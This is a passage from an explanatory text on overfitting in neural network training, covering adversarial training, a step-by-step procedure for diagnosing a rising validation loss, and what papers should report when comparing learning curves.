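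Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the overfitting is milder when the attack can change each pixel only a little.

Catastrophic overfitting is a separate failure that affects a faster form of adversarial training, which uses a single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) shows a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The training loss did not reveal the collapse because the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training. The researchers repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches to see how the collapse developed.

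### Finding out why a curve turns upward

Li and colleagues' classifier recognized overfitting from the shape of published curves with an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 would mean no errors. But the shape alone doesn't show the cause. The steps below start with the least demanding checks, most of which need only saved checkpoints.

1. Check the split. Recompute both losses at each checkpoint with the weights fixed, and look for duplicates, missing classes, and differences in source or date between the two sets. If the rise disappears with a corrected split, data preparation caused it. If the lowest point moves by many epochs from one random split to another, the validation set is probably too small.

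2. Plot the task metric. If accuracy holds or improves while loss rises, overconfidence is the main suspect, and someone who needs only the predicted class can keep training. If accuracy falls too, the predictions are getting worse. The metric has to match the intended use. In Yan and colleagues' large Muon network, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 76% to 87% between the best and last checkpoints, even as its robustness collapsed.

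3. Refit the temperature at each checkpoint. Suppose this lowers the loss of method A from 0.40 to 0.39 at epoch 4, and from 0.58 to 0.41 at epoch 8. The rise shrinks from 0.18 to 0.02, so nearly all of it was overconfidence that a single number can correct. If B's loss at epoch 8 stays at 0.38, its lead there shrinks from 0.20 to 0.03. If the loss still rises clearly after scaling, growing logits are not the only cause.

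4. Inspect the losses of individual examples. With 1,000 validation examples, an average rise of 0.18 is a total of 180, and 30 examples that each rise by 6 would account for all of it. If their labels turn out to be wrong, the validation set is partly at fault. If the labels are right, the network is making confident mistakes. A small rise on most examples points instead to a broad change, such as a mismatch between the training and validation data. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) did this for test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The last checkpoint still recognized over 95% of them when nobody altered them, so training had damaged the network's resistance to attack much more than its ability to recognize the images.

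5. Train longer, through a complete learning-rate schedule. If the loss falls below its earlier minimum, as it does with method B, stopping at the first rise would have been a mistake. If it keeps rising, the earlier checkpoint remains the best for a run of that length, though a later fall is still possible, especially with many wrong labels. A longer run usually stretches the learning-rate schedule, so its curve may differ from the old one well before the point where the old run ended.

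6. Repeat the run with several random seeds. If the curves turn upward at about the same epoch, the rise is unlikely to be an accident of one run. To compare two methods, give both the same seeds and look at the differences. Suppose B's lowest loss minus A's is −0.02, 0.01, −0.03, 0.00 and −0.01 for five seeds. The average is −0.01 with a standard error of 0.007, which is too uncertain to declare B the winner.

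A rise in test loss can have more than one cause. If temperature scaling removes half of the rise and the other half comes from a few mislabelled validation images, both findings matter.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a comparison of learning curves, and repeat it with another stopping rule, if a paper includes:

- the full training and validation curves for the loss and the task metric, including the part after the selected checkpoint;
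- the stopping rule, its patience and minimum improvement, and the maximum length of the run;
- the evaluation interval, in updates as well as epochs;
- the selected epoch, and the data and metric used to select it;
- the test scores at both the selected and final checkpoints, with their spread over seeds;
- the tuning budget for each method, including the baseline, with the range of settings tried.

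Tuning methods equally can mean giving them different settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both would put one at a disadvantage. Giving each method the same number of trials isn't perfectly fair, because some have more settings to tune, but it prevents a carefully tuned new method from being compared with an untuned baseline. The stopping point is also part of tuning, so choosing the best epoch for a new method and the last one for its baseline is unequal, even if every other setting matches.

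A short report on the example at the start of this section could read: "We trained both methods for eight epochs and evaluated them after each one. With a patience of 3 and no minimum improvement, we selected epoch 4 for A (validation loss 0.40) and epoch 8 for B (0.38). The final losses were 0.58 and 0.38." Readers can see that B's best epoch was its last, so a longer run might increase its lead. They could also work out from the full curves that A would have won with a patience of 2.
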